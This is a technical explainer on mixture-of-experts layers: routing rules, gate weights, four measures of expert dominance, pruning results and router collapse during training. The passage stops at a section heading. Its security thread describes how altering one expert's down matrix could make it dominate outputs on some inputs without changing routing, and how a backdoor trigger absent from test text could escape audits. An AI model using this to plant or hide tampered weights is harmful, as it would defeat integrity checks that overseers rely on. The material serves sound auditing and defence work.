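# Expert dominance in mixture-of-experts models and the integrity of expert weights

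## How a mixture-of-experts layer selects and combines experts

A mixture-of-experts layer is a part of a neural network that contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each input. These layers are used mainly in language models today, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). The design lets a model have far more weights, the numbers that training adjusts, than it uses for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from China, has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion per token, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

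For each token, each mixture-of-experts layer in DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs 6 of its 384 selectable experts. This sparsity matters for security because altering the weights of a few experts, whether deliberately or through a hardware fault, might change the model's behaviour on some inputs and leave the rest as it was, and ordinary testing might miss the change. How much harm one altered expert can do depends a good deal on whether its output can outweigh those of the experts that run beside it, which can mostly be worked out with a short calculation.

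### The layer inside a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token. In a large model, this vector is several thousand numbers long. In each block, an attention layer adds information from other tokens to the vector, and then a feed-forward layer adds the result of a computation on that token alone. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward layer.

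Before the layer does anything else, a normalization step rescales the stream. The usual one, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Call the stream r and the normalized vector x:

x = RMSNorm(r)

The router, a small network that scores the experts, works from x, and in the plain version of the layer so do the experts. A typical expert has three weight matrices: a gate matrix G_i, an up matrix U_i and a down matrix D_i. Its output is

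E_i(x) = D_i ( silu(G_i x) ⊙ U_i x )

The gate and up matrices each turn x into an intermediate vector, ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and the down matrix turns the product into a vector of the stream's width. The function silu(z) = z / (1 + e^−z) is near zero for very negative z and near z for large positive z, so the gate matrix in effect switches intermediate entries on and off. Recent open models still use this pattern, called SwiGLU, including the family that *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes. The gate matrix G_i is inside one expert and is different from the gate weight g_i, which comes from the router and multiplies the expert's finished output.

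The formula is linear in the down matrix, so multiplying D_i by ten makes E_i(x) ten times as long without changing its direction. During the training of DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek-AI clamped the entries of U_i x to between −10 and 10 and capped the gate side at 10, to suppress outliers that had made training unstable. Both limits apply before the down matrix, so they don't restrict how much D_i can then enlarge the output.

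The router computes one score per expert:

s_i = w_i · x + b_i

Here w_i is a row of learned weights and b_i an optional constant. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) describes this single linear map as the standard router in modern open-weight models. It is tiny next to the experts. With top-k routing, the layer keeps the k highest-scoring experts, a set T, and runs only those. Some function of the scores supplies the gate weights g_i, and the layer's output is

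h = Σ_{i in T} g_i E_i(x) + S(x)

r_new = r + h

S(x) is the summed output of any shared experts, which run for every token without being selected. A routed expert outside T contributes nothing to the output.

The last line simplifies what some 2026 models do. DeepSeek-V4 and the model described in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) both keep four parallel streams per token. In DeepSeek's version, the layer's input is a learned mixture of the four streams, and its output goes back into each stream, scaled by a factor between 0 and 2. The layer still takes in one vector and returns one, so the equation for h holds.

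### From weighted committees to top-k

The idea is about a quarter of a century older than the transformer. In 1991 Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton trained several small networks together with a gating network, whose output weighted them. Every expert ran on every input. Whichever expert did slightly better on some kind of input received more weight there, and with the weight more of the training signal, so the experts drifted apart and each took over a region of the problem. (The same feedback is a nuisance in large models, where load balancing has to hold it in check.)

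Weighting the experts in this way saves no computation, because they all still run. In January 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google Brain introduced a gate that kept the k highest scores and set all the others to minus infinity before converting the scores to weights. The other experts got a weight of exactly zero, so they did not need to run. The transformer appeared five months later, and researchers soon combined it with mixture-of-experts layers. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this work from Google's GShard, a translation model with more than 600 billion weights that ran two experts per token, to Switch Transformer, which ran only one, and Mixtral, a downloadable model that ran two of the eight experts in each layer.

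When a layer has only a few large experts, each tends to learn the same common material. DeepSeek addressed this by using many smaller experts and making a few of them shared. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives the definitions now in general use. A routed expert is one that the router weights or selects, while a shared expert is always active and does not depend on the router. The shared experts are meant to learn grammar and other things every sentence needs, so that the routed experts can learn the rest.

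### One token, four experts

Suppose a layer has four routed experts, the router gives them scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for a token, and k is 2. The first two experts run, and open models differ in how they weight the two outputs.

The oldest answer is the softmax, which raises e to each score and divides by the total:

p_i = e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j)

The four exponentials are 7.389, 2.718, 1 and 0.368, with a sum of 11.475, so the softmax values are 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. Some models use the first two values unchanged as gate weights. These sum to 0.881, because the models discard the 0.119 assigned to the experts that did not run. Other models renormalize the two values by dividing them by their sum, which gives 0.731 and 0.269.

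A sigmoid router applies σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−s) to each score separately. Scores of 2 and 1 give 0.881 and 0.731, which renormalize to about 0.546 and 0.454. DeepSeek-V4 replaces the sigmoid with the square root of the softplus function, √ln(1 + e^s). For the same scores, this gives 1.458 and 1.146, which renormalize to 0.560 and 0.440.

| Rule | Gate weight, expert 1 | Gate weight, expert 2 | Sum |
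|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, raw | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.881 |
| Softmax, renormalized | 0.731 | 0.269 | 1 |
| Sigmoid, renormalized | 0.546 | 0.454 | 1 |
| Root of softplus, renormalized | 0.560 | 0.440 | 1 |

Renormalization removes the router's control over the total weight given to the selected experts. Without it, the sum of the gate weights depends on how concentrated the router's scores are. If 64 experts have identical scores and k = 8, the kept weights sum to 8/64, or 0.125, and the experts change the residual stream very little. With renormalization, the weights sum to 1 on every token. When k = 1, the single selected expert therefore always has a weight of exactly 1, as Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) note in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, so its score affects whether it runs but not how much its output is weighted.

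Applying a softmax to only the kept scores gives the same result as applying it to all the scores and then renormalizing; e² / (e² + e¹) is again 0.731. Shazeer's 2017 gate was therefore renormalized. Papers sometimes misstate which rule a model uses. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* defines the standard layer with a softmax over only the selected experts, and its test models include OLMoE, a small open model. But *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) and *What We Keep of What We Forget* (Ali, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) independently list OLMoE among the models that keep raw probabilities. Their account is more reliable, because both papers study this choice directly and found that swapping one rule for the other in a trained model damages it.

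In a softmax, one expert's value can rise only if others fall. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) attributes the unbounded growth of scores during training to this competition, and favors the sigmoid because it decouples the experts. Renormalization restores some of the coupling, but only among the selected experts. Adding 3 to all four scores in the example leaves the softmax values unchanged, because they depend only on differences between scores, but it changes the sigmoid values. With a sigmoid, scores of 5 and 4 give weights of 0.503 and 0.497 after renormalization, so a router that scores all its chosen experts highly weights them almost equally.

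Many sigmoid routers also use one set of numbers to select experts and another to weight them. *Affinity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the rule in DeepSeek-V3, the predecessor of V4, in which each expert has a bias that training raises or lowers to even out the load. The router adds this bias to the expert's sigmoid value when selecting experts, but not when computing gate weights. If the third expert in the example has a bias of 0.3, its sigmoid value of 0.5 rises to 0.8, which exceeds the second expert's 0.731, so experts 1 and 3 run. Their original sigmoid values, 0.881 and 0.5, give gate weights of 0.638 and 0.362.

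Selection is abrupt under all of these rules. If the third expert's score rises from 0 past 1, with no bias applied, the second expert's contribution drops to zero at the crossing and the third's appears at full weight. Tran and colleagues treat this discontinuity as the main mathematical difficulty of sparse layers. They also draw a consequence from it that bears on security. Nothing constrains what an expert computes on inputs where the router does not select it, so two models whose experts differ only on those inputs look identical from outside.

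### The rules in current models

The table gives the settings for several open models. Its smaller ones are there because researchers have taken them apart most thoroughly. For those, the entries come from Cheng and colleagues, Ali and colleagues and *When Are Experts Misrouted?*

| Model | Routed experts per layer | k | Gate function | Renormalized | Shared experts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
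| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | softmax | no | 0 | Ali and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | softmax | no | 2 | Ali and colleagues |
| Granite-3.0-3B | 40 | 8 | softmax | yes | 0 | Ali and colleagues |
| Moonlight-16B | 64 | 6 | sigmoid | yes | 2 | Ali and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B | 128 | 8 | softmax | yes | 0 | Cheng and colleagues; *When Are Experts Misrouted?* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 256 | 6 | root of softplus | yes, as in V3 | 1 | DeepSeek-AI |
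| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 384 | 6 | root of softplus | yes, as in V3 | 1 | DeepSeek-AI |

The "as in V3" is an inference, though a safe one. DeepSeek-AI lists its changes to the V3 layer, renormalization is not among them, and V3's settings apply to whatever the V4 report leaves unspecified. In one unusual change from that list, a fixed hash function picks the experts in the first three mixture-of-experts layers of both V4 models. It uses only the token's identity, so the same word piece always goes to the same experts, whatever the sentence around it. The two larger K2-Horizon models do no routing in their first three layers, which have ordinary feed-forward networks instead.

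Developers have increased the number of experts much faster than k, the number the router selects for each token. The Korean model A.X K1 has 192 routed experts per layer, of which 8 run on each token, plus a shared expert (*A.X K1 Technical Report*, 2026). Its successor, A.X K2, has 256 routed experts and still runs 8 (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026). The total number of weights rose from 519 billion to 688 billion between the two models, while the number active per token stayed at 33 billion. The share of routed experts that run on each token has fallen from a quarter in Mixtral to 1.6 percent in DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

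The largest example is Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. Moonshot's Kimi announcement lists 2.8 trillion parameters, with 16 of 896 experts active. (These settings are K3's; a successor, K3.1 Pro, followed on November 4, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.) Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), who wrote GPU code for the layer at Alibaba, describe the whole computation in *GC-MoE K3*. The router turns the 7,168 entries of x into 896 scores and passes them through a sigmoid. It adds a bias only to select the top 16, then renormalizes their unbiased values. The model's published configuration file, quoted in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, gives the same counts, sigmoid and renormalization.

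What happens next departs from the plain layer. A matrix Q, common to all the routed experts, first compresses x to a vector z of 3,584 entries. The 16 experts work on z, and a second common matrix P expands their normalized sum back to full width:

h = P · RMSNorm( c Σ_{i in T} g_i E_i(z) ) + S(x)

The two shared experts skip the compression and read x itself. Engineers at Nvidia developed this arrangement under the name LatentMoE. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) explains that narrower experts require less data movement, both to load their weights and to send them inputs, so a model can have more of them. K3 halves the width, so its 896 narrow experts take the same space as 448 full-width ones. Having more experts and a larger k also allows many more combinations, which the Nvidia engineers consider a gain in quality. Each layer of K3 has about 7 × 10³³ possible sets of 16 experts, too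 many to test one by one.

K3's experts also limit their intermediate entries to at most 100 in absolute value. They replace SwiGLU with a function that Li and colleagues write as [4 tanh(a/4) σ(a)] · [25 tanh(u/25)], where a is an entry from the gate matrix and u is one from the up matrix. As with DeepSeek's clamps, the down matrix comes after the limit. Each K3 expert has three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072, or about 33 million weights, which is about 0.001% of the model.

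The constant c in the K3 equation is a fixed scaling factor that some models apply to the routed sum. In a plain layer, it changes the balance between the routed experts and the combination of shared experts and residual stream, but not the proportions among the routed experts. In K3 it hardly affects that balance, because the RMSNorm divides out any common factor, and Li and colleagues leave it at 1 in their benchmark. The same normalization fixes the overall size of the routed sum whatever the experts' outputs, which partly protects the rest of the model from an oversized expert. It doesn't stop that expert from dominating the sum. If one expert's contribution is a hundred times longer than all the others together, it makes up nearly the whole sum both before and after normalization.

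### The router reads the input, not the outputs

In every model above, the gate weights depend on the layer's input and the router's parameters. The expert outputs, E_i(x), do not appear in the formulas for s_i, p_i or g_i. In a large deployment, the experts of one layer are spread over many GPUs (with 32 GPUs, each holds 28 of K3's 896 experts), so the router must select experts before the system can send a token's data to the GPUs that hold them. In the Alibaba implementation, the gate weights stay in memory while the experts run. The program then multiplies each expert's output by its stored gate weight and adds the results, without revising the weights based on the outputs.

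Enlarging an expert's weights does not lower its gate weight on that token. In the earlier four-expert layer, the renormalized softmax weights were 0.731 and 0.269. If the first expert's output is (1, 0) and the second's is (0, 1), the routed sum is (0.731, 0.269). Multiplying the second expert's down matrix by ten leaves the gate weights unchanged, because the router has the same input x and the same parameters, but the sum becomes (0.731, 2.69). It now points mostly in the direction of the second expert's output, even though the first expert's gate weight is nearly three times as large.

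Enlarging an expert's matrices does not raise its gate weight, and an expert adds nothing to the output for a token unless the router selects it. Changing only one expert's weights therefore affects only the tokens that the router already sends to it. Directly sending it more tokens would also require changing the router.

Training adjusts the router according to how much each expert's output helped, so the router would gradually learn to avoid a favoured expert that began to produce nonsense. After training, this correction stops. *Affinity Is Not Enough* objects on related grounds that the biases in the DeepSeek-V3 rule track how often an expert runs, not how accurate it is, and that no term in the gate responds to an expert's errors. Some experimental routers use more than x. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) tests one that also reads a separate state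 vector, and compares it with routing from x only, which it calls ordinary mixture-of-experts routing. By contrast, the hashed layers of DeepSeek-V4 choose experts without using x.

All of this applies to one token in one layer. The enlarged h enters the residual stream, and attention layers can carry its effects to later tokens. Routers in later layers receive a normalized copy of the changed stream, so they may well select different experts.

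## Four meanings of dominance: load, gate weight, output size and effect

An expert with an enlarged down matrix can produce much larger outputs than the other experts without gaining any gate weight. Whether it dominates depends on the measure used. The four common measures are load, gate weight, output size and effect, and those that are easy to record are often used as proxies for the others.

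### Definitions

An expert's load is the fraction of tokens for which the router selects it. Over a sample of M tokens,

L_i = (number of tokens with i in T) / M

The loads in a layer add up to k. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro they average 1.6 percent, so an expert with a load of 10 percent would process about six times as many tokens as the average expert. Counting the router's choices is enough to measure load.

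The gate weight g_i belongs to a single token. With renormalization, an even split gives each selected expert 1/k. Unlike load and gate weight, the routed share depends on what the expert computes:

q_i(x) = ‖g_i E_i(x)‖ / Σ_{j in T} ‖g_j E_j(x)‖

The double bars mean a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An expert that does not run has a share of zero, and the shares on one token add up to 1. To measure the shares, a program has to record each expert's output before the layer adds the outputs together.

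Causal effect concerns the model's answer. Choose a number A that describes the answer, such as the probability of the correct next word or the percentage of inputs on which a planted behaviour appears. Then change one expert and run the model again:

effect = A(after the change) − A(before the change)

Removing an expert tests whether the model needs it. If someone has altered the model, restoring one expert's original weights tests whether the altered behaviour depends on that expert. Putting one altered expert into the original model tests whether that expert is enough to produce the behaviour. The results can differ when two altered experts can each produce the behaviour alone, because inserting either one into the original model produces it, but restoring only one in the altered model doesn't remove it.

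### Cases in which they come apart

Suppose a router gives two experts gate weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their outputs have lengths 1 and 8. The weighted outputs have lengths 0.8 and 1.6. The second expert accounts for two thirds of the sum of these lengths, even though its gate weight is a quarter of the first's.

A large share guarantees little either. Suppose the contributions of three experts lie along one direction and measure +1, −1 and 0.1. Their lengths add up to 2.1, so the third expert's share is 0.1/2.1, or 4.8 percent. But the other two cancel, and the third supplies the whole sum. (Supplying the whole sum is still different from having the largest effect. Subtracting the third contribution takes the sum from 0.1 to 0, while subtracting the first takes it to −0.9.)

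An expert that receives few tokens can still have a large effect on them. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes tests that blocked the router from choosing one particular expert. Blocking the matching expert cut the probability of the expected words by 33.7 percent on prompts about time and by 23.2 percent on prompts about places. Blocking a random expert had no effect. For number words and discourse words, blocking the matching expert also had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected it on the test prompts. An expert's measured effect therefore depends on whether the router selects it on the test text.

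Larger groups of experts behave similarly. In *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) removed the DeepSeek-R1 experts that ranked high only on mathematics. The model's score fell by 9.75 points on a mathematics competition and 1.72 on science questions, and rose by 1.95 on coding.

### What an average hides

Since an expert's share is zero wherever it does not run, its average over all tokens splits into two factors:

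average share = load × average share when selected

An expert that runs on one token in a thousand, with a 95 percent share on those tokens, has an average share of 0.00095 across all tokens. An expert that runs on a fifth of tokens with a 10 percent share has an average of 0.02, about 21 times as high. A ranking by average share would put the first expert near the bottom, though it supplies nearly everything the routed experts add when it runs. For any score that is zero on unselected tokens, the average over all tokens equals the fraction of tokens the expert runs on times its average score on those tokens. Li and Xu (2026) state this identity in *FN-Prune* for the score they use to choose which experts to delete.

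*Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* (2026) defines separate measures of expert usage for single samples and for all samples together. Both use a formula that turns a set of routing weights into a percentage, from 0 when one expert has all the weight to 100 when the weights are equal. Local usage applies the formula to each sample and then averages the results, while global usage averages the weights across samples and then applies the formula. If a layer has two experts and each takes all the weight on half the samples, local usage is 0 percent and global usage is 100 percent.

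Dividing by load doesn't fully solve the problem. An expert whose share is 10 percent on 99 tokens and 95 percent on one other still averages under 11 percent. Finding that token requires looking at the expert's highest shares.

### Measurements in trained models

Training could in principle make the four measures agree, and in some models it does so for gate weight and output length. In *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran every expert on the layer's ordinary input, including those the router had not selected. In Mixtral, the two selected experts usually had the longest outputs. The link was weaker in DeepSeekMoE, and Lo and colleagues found none in Grok-1, an open model from xAI.

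*Multi-View Latent MoE* (2026) reports a similar test with 256 experts per layer. The rank correlation between router scores and output lengths was only 0.12 (1 would be perfect agreement). But that test divides each output's length by the same expert's average output length, so enlarging the down matrix tenfold multiplies both numbers by ten and leaves the ratio unchanged. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) compares the intermediate vectors G_i x and U_i x inside selected and unselected experts. Both were longer in selected experts in every layer of OLMoE, but in a DeepSeek model the difference for G_i x was small and varied from layer to layer.

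The link from any of these quantities to the model's answer is weaker still. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested it in three small open models in *From Observation to Intervention*. At each of 200 positions in a text, they ranked the active experts by a statistic averaged over the whole text, such as load, output length or gate weight when active. They set the top expert's output to zero, then the bottom one's, and compared how much each change harmed the prediction of the next token. Across 60 combinations of model, layer and statistic, no statistic reliably identified the expert that mattered more. The gate weight on the token itself identified it once, weakly, in OLMoE's last layer. With 200 positions per test, the experiment could have missed small effects, and Engmann and colleagues claim only that they found no reliable one.

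They also found that in Qwen1.5-MoE, experts with higher gate weights moved the residual stream further, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.74 depending on the layer. But the distance moved, ‖g_i E_i(x)‖, which is the numerator of the routed share, had a correlation of only 0.08 to 0.39 with importance at the model's output.

One reason is that most layers have plenty of spare capacity on most tokens. When Engmann and colleagues switched off seven of OLMoE's eight active experts in a single layer, the average loss rose by at most 0.083 in the early and middle layers they tested, equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct token by 8 percent. In the last layer the average rise was 0.431, but the median stayed below 0.02 because the damage fell on a minority of positions. At the worst 5 percent of positions, the loss rose by at least 2.6, enough to divide the correct token's probability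 by about 14.

Engmann and colleagues conclude that methods for deleting experts succeed because early layers are so redundant that nearly any ranking will do. That can't be the whole explanation. Dong and colleagues kept a quarter or half of the 256 experts per layer in two large DeepSeek models, chosen by different rankings, and averaged the scores on eight tests:

| Experts kept by | R1, 128 kept | R1, 64 kept | V3-0324, 128 kept | V3-0324, 64 kept |
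|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 17.4 | 3.3 | 21.8 | 3.5 |
| Load | 31.6 | 2.6 | 51.4 | 31.7 |
| Summed gate weight | 56.5 | 8.8 | 53.8 | 37.7 |
| Gate weight × output length, with token weighting | 66.6 | 45.2 | 54.1 | 49.2 |

The intact models scored 67.2 and 54.1. With 64 experts kept in R1, ranking by load did no better than chance. Li and Xu found something similar in OLMoE, one of the models in the audit. They deleted the same number of experts per layer using either their own score or a ranking by load, then measured perplexity, which rises as a model predicts text worse. The choice made little difference when they deleted a quarter of the experts. When they deleted half, perplexity was 32.5 with their score and 49.1 with load. Redundancy among the experts probably makes the rankings interchangeable until deletion removes it.

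### Removal is several different operations

Take again the experts with weights 0.8 and 0.2 and output lengths 1 and 8, and let both outputs point the same way, so that the routed sum is 2.4. Subtracting the first expert's contribution leaves 1.6. But if the layer renormalizes the surviving weight, the second expert's weight rises from 0.2 to 1 and the sum jumps to 8. Removing the expert with the smaller share has more than tripled the output. Li and Xu give the general formula. With y for the routed sum, subtraction changes it by −g_i E_i(x), and removal with renormalization changes it by

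g_i / (1 − g_i) · (y − E_i(x))

In practice, when an expert is removed, the router also selects the next-ranked one. *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the total change in a layer's output into the lost contribution and these rerouting effects. The lists of lowest-ranked experts made with and without the rerouting effects overlapped by about 95 percent or more in most cases and by just over 85 percent in the worst. Those were ordinary trained models, though, and the two-expert example shows that a single oversized output can make rerouting the larger part of the change.

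Rerouting also affects benchmark scores. Ali and colleagues deleted experts from OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which use raw softmax weights, and then either renormalized the surviving weights or kept their trained scale. With the same experts deleted, renormalizing lowered average accuracy on nine tasks by a further 0.8 to 8.5 points. A claim about an expert's causal effect is therefore incomplete unless it states how the remaining experts were treated.

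### Shares need a scale

The routed share compares experts with each other and leaves out everything else in the stream. Contributions of length 0.9 and 0.1 give the first expert a share of 90 percent, and so do contributions of 90 and 10. If the residual stream has a length of 100, the expert barely disturbs it in the first case and rivals it in the second. A shared expert's output can dwarf the routed sum in the same way. The share should therefore come with a second ratio, which sets the contribution against the stream it joins, including any shared experts' output:

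‖g_i E_i(x)‖ / ‖r + S(x)‖

Engmann and colleagues found that silencing one expert moved OLMoE's residual stream 41 times as far in the last layer as in the first. Measuring each expert's contribution as a share within its layer hides this difference. In Kimi K3, the contributions have to be compared after they pass through the common matrix P, because P can stretch some directions more than others.

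A contribution's direction matters as well as its length, because the stream passes through an RMSNorm before the next layer. A contribution that points along the stream only adds length, which the RMSNorm then divides out, while one at right angles changes the stream's direction. If the stream has length 100 and the contribution has length 10, the perpendicular contribution turns the stream by about 6 degrees, and the parallel one leaves the normalized vector almost unchanged (though later additions to the longer stream will count for slightly less). Li and Xu's score accounts for this by computing the next RMSNorm's output with and without each contribution.

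Dong and colleagues use a simpler correction, the token weighting in the table, which gives a token more weight the more the routed experts change the direction of its residual stream. Applying this weighting to gate weight times output length raised R1's score on coding problems from 27.5 to 42.5 when 64 experts were kept.

### Which measure for which purpose

Load is the measure that matters for hardware, because an expert must process every token it receives, however small the gate weight. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer et al., 2017), which introduced the top-k gate, distinguishes load from "importance", the sum of an expert's gate weights over a batch. An expert that receives ten tokens at a weight of 0.9 has an importance of 9, and so does one that receives ninety at 0.1, but the second has nine times the work. Training for equal importance alone could therefore still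 overload some machines.

For compression, the right measure depends on what the smaller model is for. Liu and colleagues found that load and gate weight vary a great deal with the sample text, so they recommend using load and gate weight only for a model with one known task. For a general-purpose model, they recommend the average output length over an expert's own tokens. Li and Xu got their best overall results by averaging over all tokens instead, which makes the score depend on load. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because Li and Xu scored the experts and measured perplexity on parts of the same text collection, which is close to having one known task.

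Interpreting what a model's parts do requires measuring contributions for each token, and sometimes for units smaller than an expert. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the gate-weighted contributions of single neurons, the intermediate entries inside an expert. During pre-training, the ranking of neurons kept shifting while the ranking of whole experts stayed comparatively stable. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) studied very small models and defined specialization by which input features an expert represents cleanly, without reference to load.

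Security checks need all four measures, and the extremes matter more than the averages. Load bounds the fraction of tokens an altered expert can affect directly in its layer. The expert's highest shares, compared with the residual stream, show where it could overwhelm the other experts, but only an intervention shows whether it changed the answer. A high share does not prove tampering, since some untampered models contain super experts, whose outputs are extreme. A low average does not rule it out either, because a backdoor's trigger may never occur in the test text, and without the trigger the altered expert may run rarely or produce nothing unusual when it runs.

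## How training concentrates tokens on a few experts, and what prevents it

Developers usually initialise a router's weights at or near zero, so at first it favours no expert. This balance seldom lasts without an added mechanism. According to *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), routers tend to settle on a small subset of experts, and only those experts keep learning. In the extreme case, called router collapse, a few experts process nearly every token and the layer's other experts go almost unused.

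*Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) traces the first description of this problem to work by Eigen and colleagues in 2013, before the transformer was introduced. Shazeer and colleagues also encountered it in 2017 and observed that the imbalance reinforces itself, because the favoured experts train faster and the router then selects them even more often.

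### The gradient behind the loop

Training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Take a layer with renormalized softmax weights and no shared experts, and hold the selected set T fixed. Raising the score of expert j raises its own gate weight and lowers those of the other selected experts:

∂g_i / ∂s_j = g_i ( [i = j] − g_j )

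The square bracket equals 1 if i and j are the same expert and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by each E_i(x) and adding up gives the effect on the layer's output:

∂h / ∂s_j = g_j ( E_j(x) − h )

Raising a score therefore pulls the layer's output toward that expert's own output. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, derive this formula and the matching one for the expert's weights. With δ for the gradient of the loss with respect to h, the two are

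gradient for score s_j = g_j δ · ( E_j(x) − h )

gradient for expert j's weights = g_j J_jᵀ δ

where J_j records how the expert's output changes with its weights. Both are zero if the router did not select expert j for the token.

If one expert is slightly better than the current mixture on some kind of token, training raises its score on those tokens. It then receives more of them and a larger g_j, which makes its weight updates larger, so it improves faster than the other experts. An expert that drops out of the top k on those tokens learns nothing more from them. *Input Domain Aware MoE* (2025) calls this a "rich-get-richer" dynamic and says the resulting imbalance may be irreversible.

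In practice, the factor g_j probably matters less than which experts are selected. Most large models are trained with Adam or a similar optimizer, which rescales each weight's updates by their recent size. Chen and colleagues note that this gives the experts similar learning speeds, but it can't help an expert that receives no tokens.

The loop also spreads from one token to others like it. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* shows that the router's row for an expert and the rows of that expert's gate and up matrices all receive updates along the same vector x. Adding a multiple of x to the router's row raises the expert's score on later tokens that point in a similar direction, while the updates to the gate and up matrices fit the expert to that direction. This overlap affects the loss in OLMoE. In 15 of its 16 layers, removing the router's direction from the selected experts'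 inputs, with the selection and gate weights unchanged, raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical comparison direction.

The size of an expert's output affects how fast its score moves, because E_j(x) appears in the gradient for the score. In the earlier example, gate weights of 0.731 and 0.269 multiplied outputs of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The derivative of h with respect to the second score is 0.269 × (−0.731, 0.731), or (−0.197, 0.197). If the second expert's down matrix grows tenfold, the derivative becomes (−0.197, 1.97), about seven times as long. An oversized expert's score can therefore rise or fall quickly during training, depending on whether its output helps or hurts, though Adam again dampens the difference in speed.

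Other gates change the details:

- With k = 1 and renormalization, h equals E_j(x), so the derivative is zero and the main loss teaches the router nothing.
- With a renormalized sigmoid, the derivative gains a factor of 1 − σ(s_j), so scores that are already high move slowly.
- With raw softmax weights, the score of an unselected expert does receive a gradient, because it appears in the softmax's denominator. The derivative is −p_j h, which contains nothing about what that expert would have produced. *VER* (2025), a study of robot vision, makes the same point about its own router, whose updates compare only the active experts with the mixture.

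The missing gradient causes trouble in reinforcement learning, where one program usually generates the answers and another computes the updates. Rounding differences or slightly older weights can make the two programs route the same token to different experts. Jin and colleagues point out that if two experts have equal outputs and equal gate weights, swapping them does not change the model's probabilities, yet only the expert that the training program selects learns from the token. The model's outputs therefore may not reveal which experts training is changing. One fix is to replay the selections recorded during generation when computing the update, but this withholds gradients from experts that the current router would have chosen. Jin and colleagues instead discarded the 8 percent of answers with the most routing disagreement and corrected the token probabilities of the rest. When generation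 and training ran independently, their method scored an average of 4.5 points higher than replay on two mathematics competitions.

### When experts specialize

If nothing counteracted the loop, every layer would collapse. Chen and colleagues studied why experts that start out nearly identical can instead divide the work, and proved a result for artificial data. Each example belongs to one of K clusters and consists of several vectors, called patches. One patch points along a label direction specific to the cluster, and its sign gives the label. Another patch identifies the cluster. A third is a decoy that points along a different cluster's label direction with a random sign, and the rest are noise.

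When the decoys are as strong as the real signals, any network that applies one function to every patch and adds the results can be at most 87.5 percent accurate. This limit applies to a single expert of the type studied, but a mixture of these experts can classify nearly every example correctly. After training, the experts form K groups, each accurate on one cluster, and the router almost always sends an example to the right group.

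In the first stage of the proof, random noise added to the scores outweighs the router's tiny preferences, so every expert receives a roughly even sample. Each expert's random initial weights lean toward one cluster's label direction, and this lean grows fastest. In the second stage, the router learns to recognize the clusters and match them to the experts.

The theorem assumes top-1 routing, noise in the selection, somewhat more experts than clusters, and small convolutional experts with a cubic activation function. Most importantly, it assumes a training rule that rescales every expert's gradient to the same length, however many examples the expert received. Chen and colleagues say that this rescaling breaks the self-reinforcing loop. The theorem therefore explains how specialization can arise once something has stopped the loop, but it does not establish whether ordinary training would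 produce specialization.

The nonlinear activation matters too. In one set of experiments with four clusters and eight experts, mixtures with cubic experts reached 99.5 percent accuracy, while mixtures with linear experts reached 93.0 percent. The linear experts could have represented the solution, but their router kept mixing the clusters. Clusters in the data matter as well. On ordinary image classification, a mixture of ResNet18 networks did no better than a single one (95.3 against 95.5 percent). On detecting whether an image had been rotated, a task built to have hidden clusters, the mixture scored 92.6 percent and the single network 88.2 percent.

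Experts can specialize without sharing the load evenly. In one run that reached 100 percent accuracy, the router began by sending each of the eight experts about 2,000 of the 16,000 examples. By the end, four experts each received one cluster of about 4,000 examples, and the other four received none. In theory, experts in the same group should share a cluster's examples almost equally. The theorem concerns inputs of very high dimension, and the experiment used 50 dimensions, so the result doesn't strictly contradict it. But the result suggests that idle experts can appear even under a training rule designed to prevent the loop.

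Liao and Kyrillidis (2025), in *Guided by the Experts*, run every expert instead of only the top one and weight each expert's output with a sigmoid. They train a student mixture to reproduce the outputs of a teacher mixture on random Gaussian inputs. They prove that the student recovers the teacher's experts one after another, and that the experts' learning guides the router's. In their simulation, 5 of the student's 25 experts each matched one of the teacher's 5, and the other 20 learned almost nothing and could be deleted.

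### Whether a neglected expert can recover

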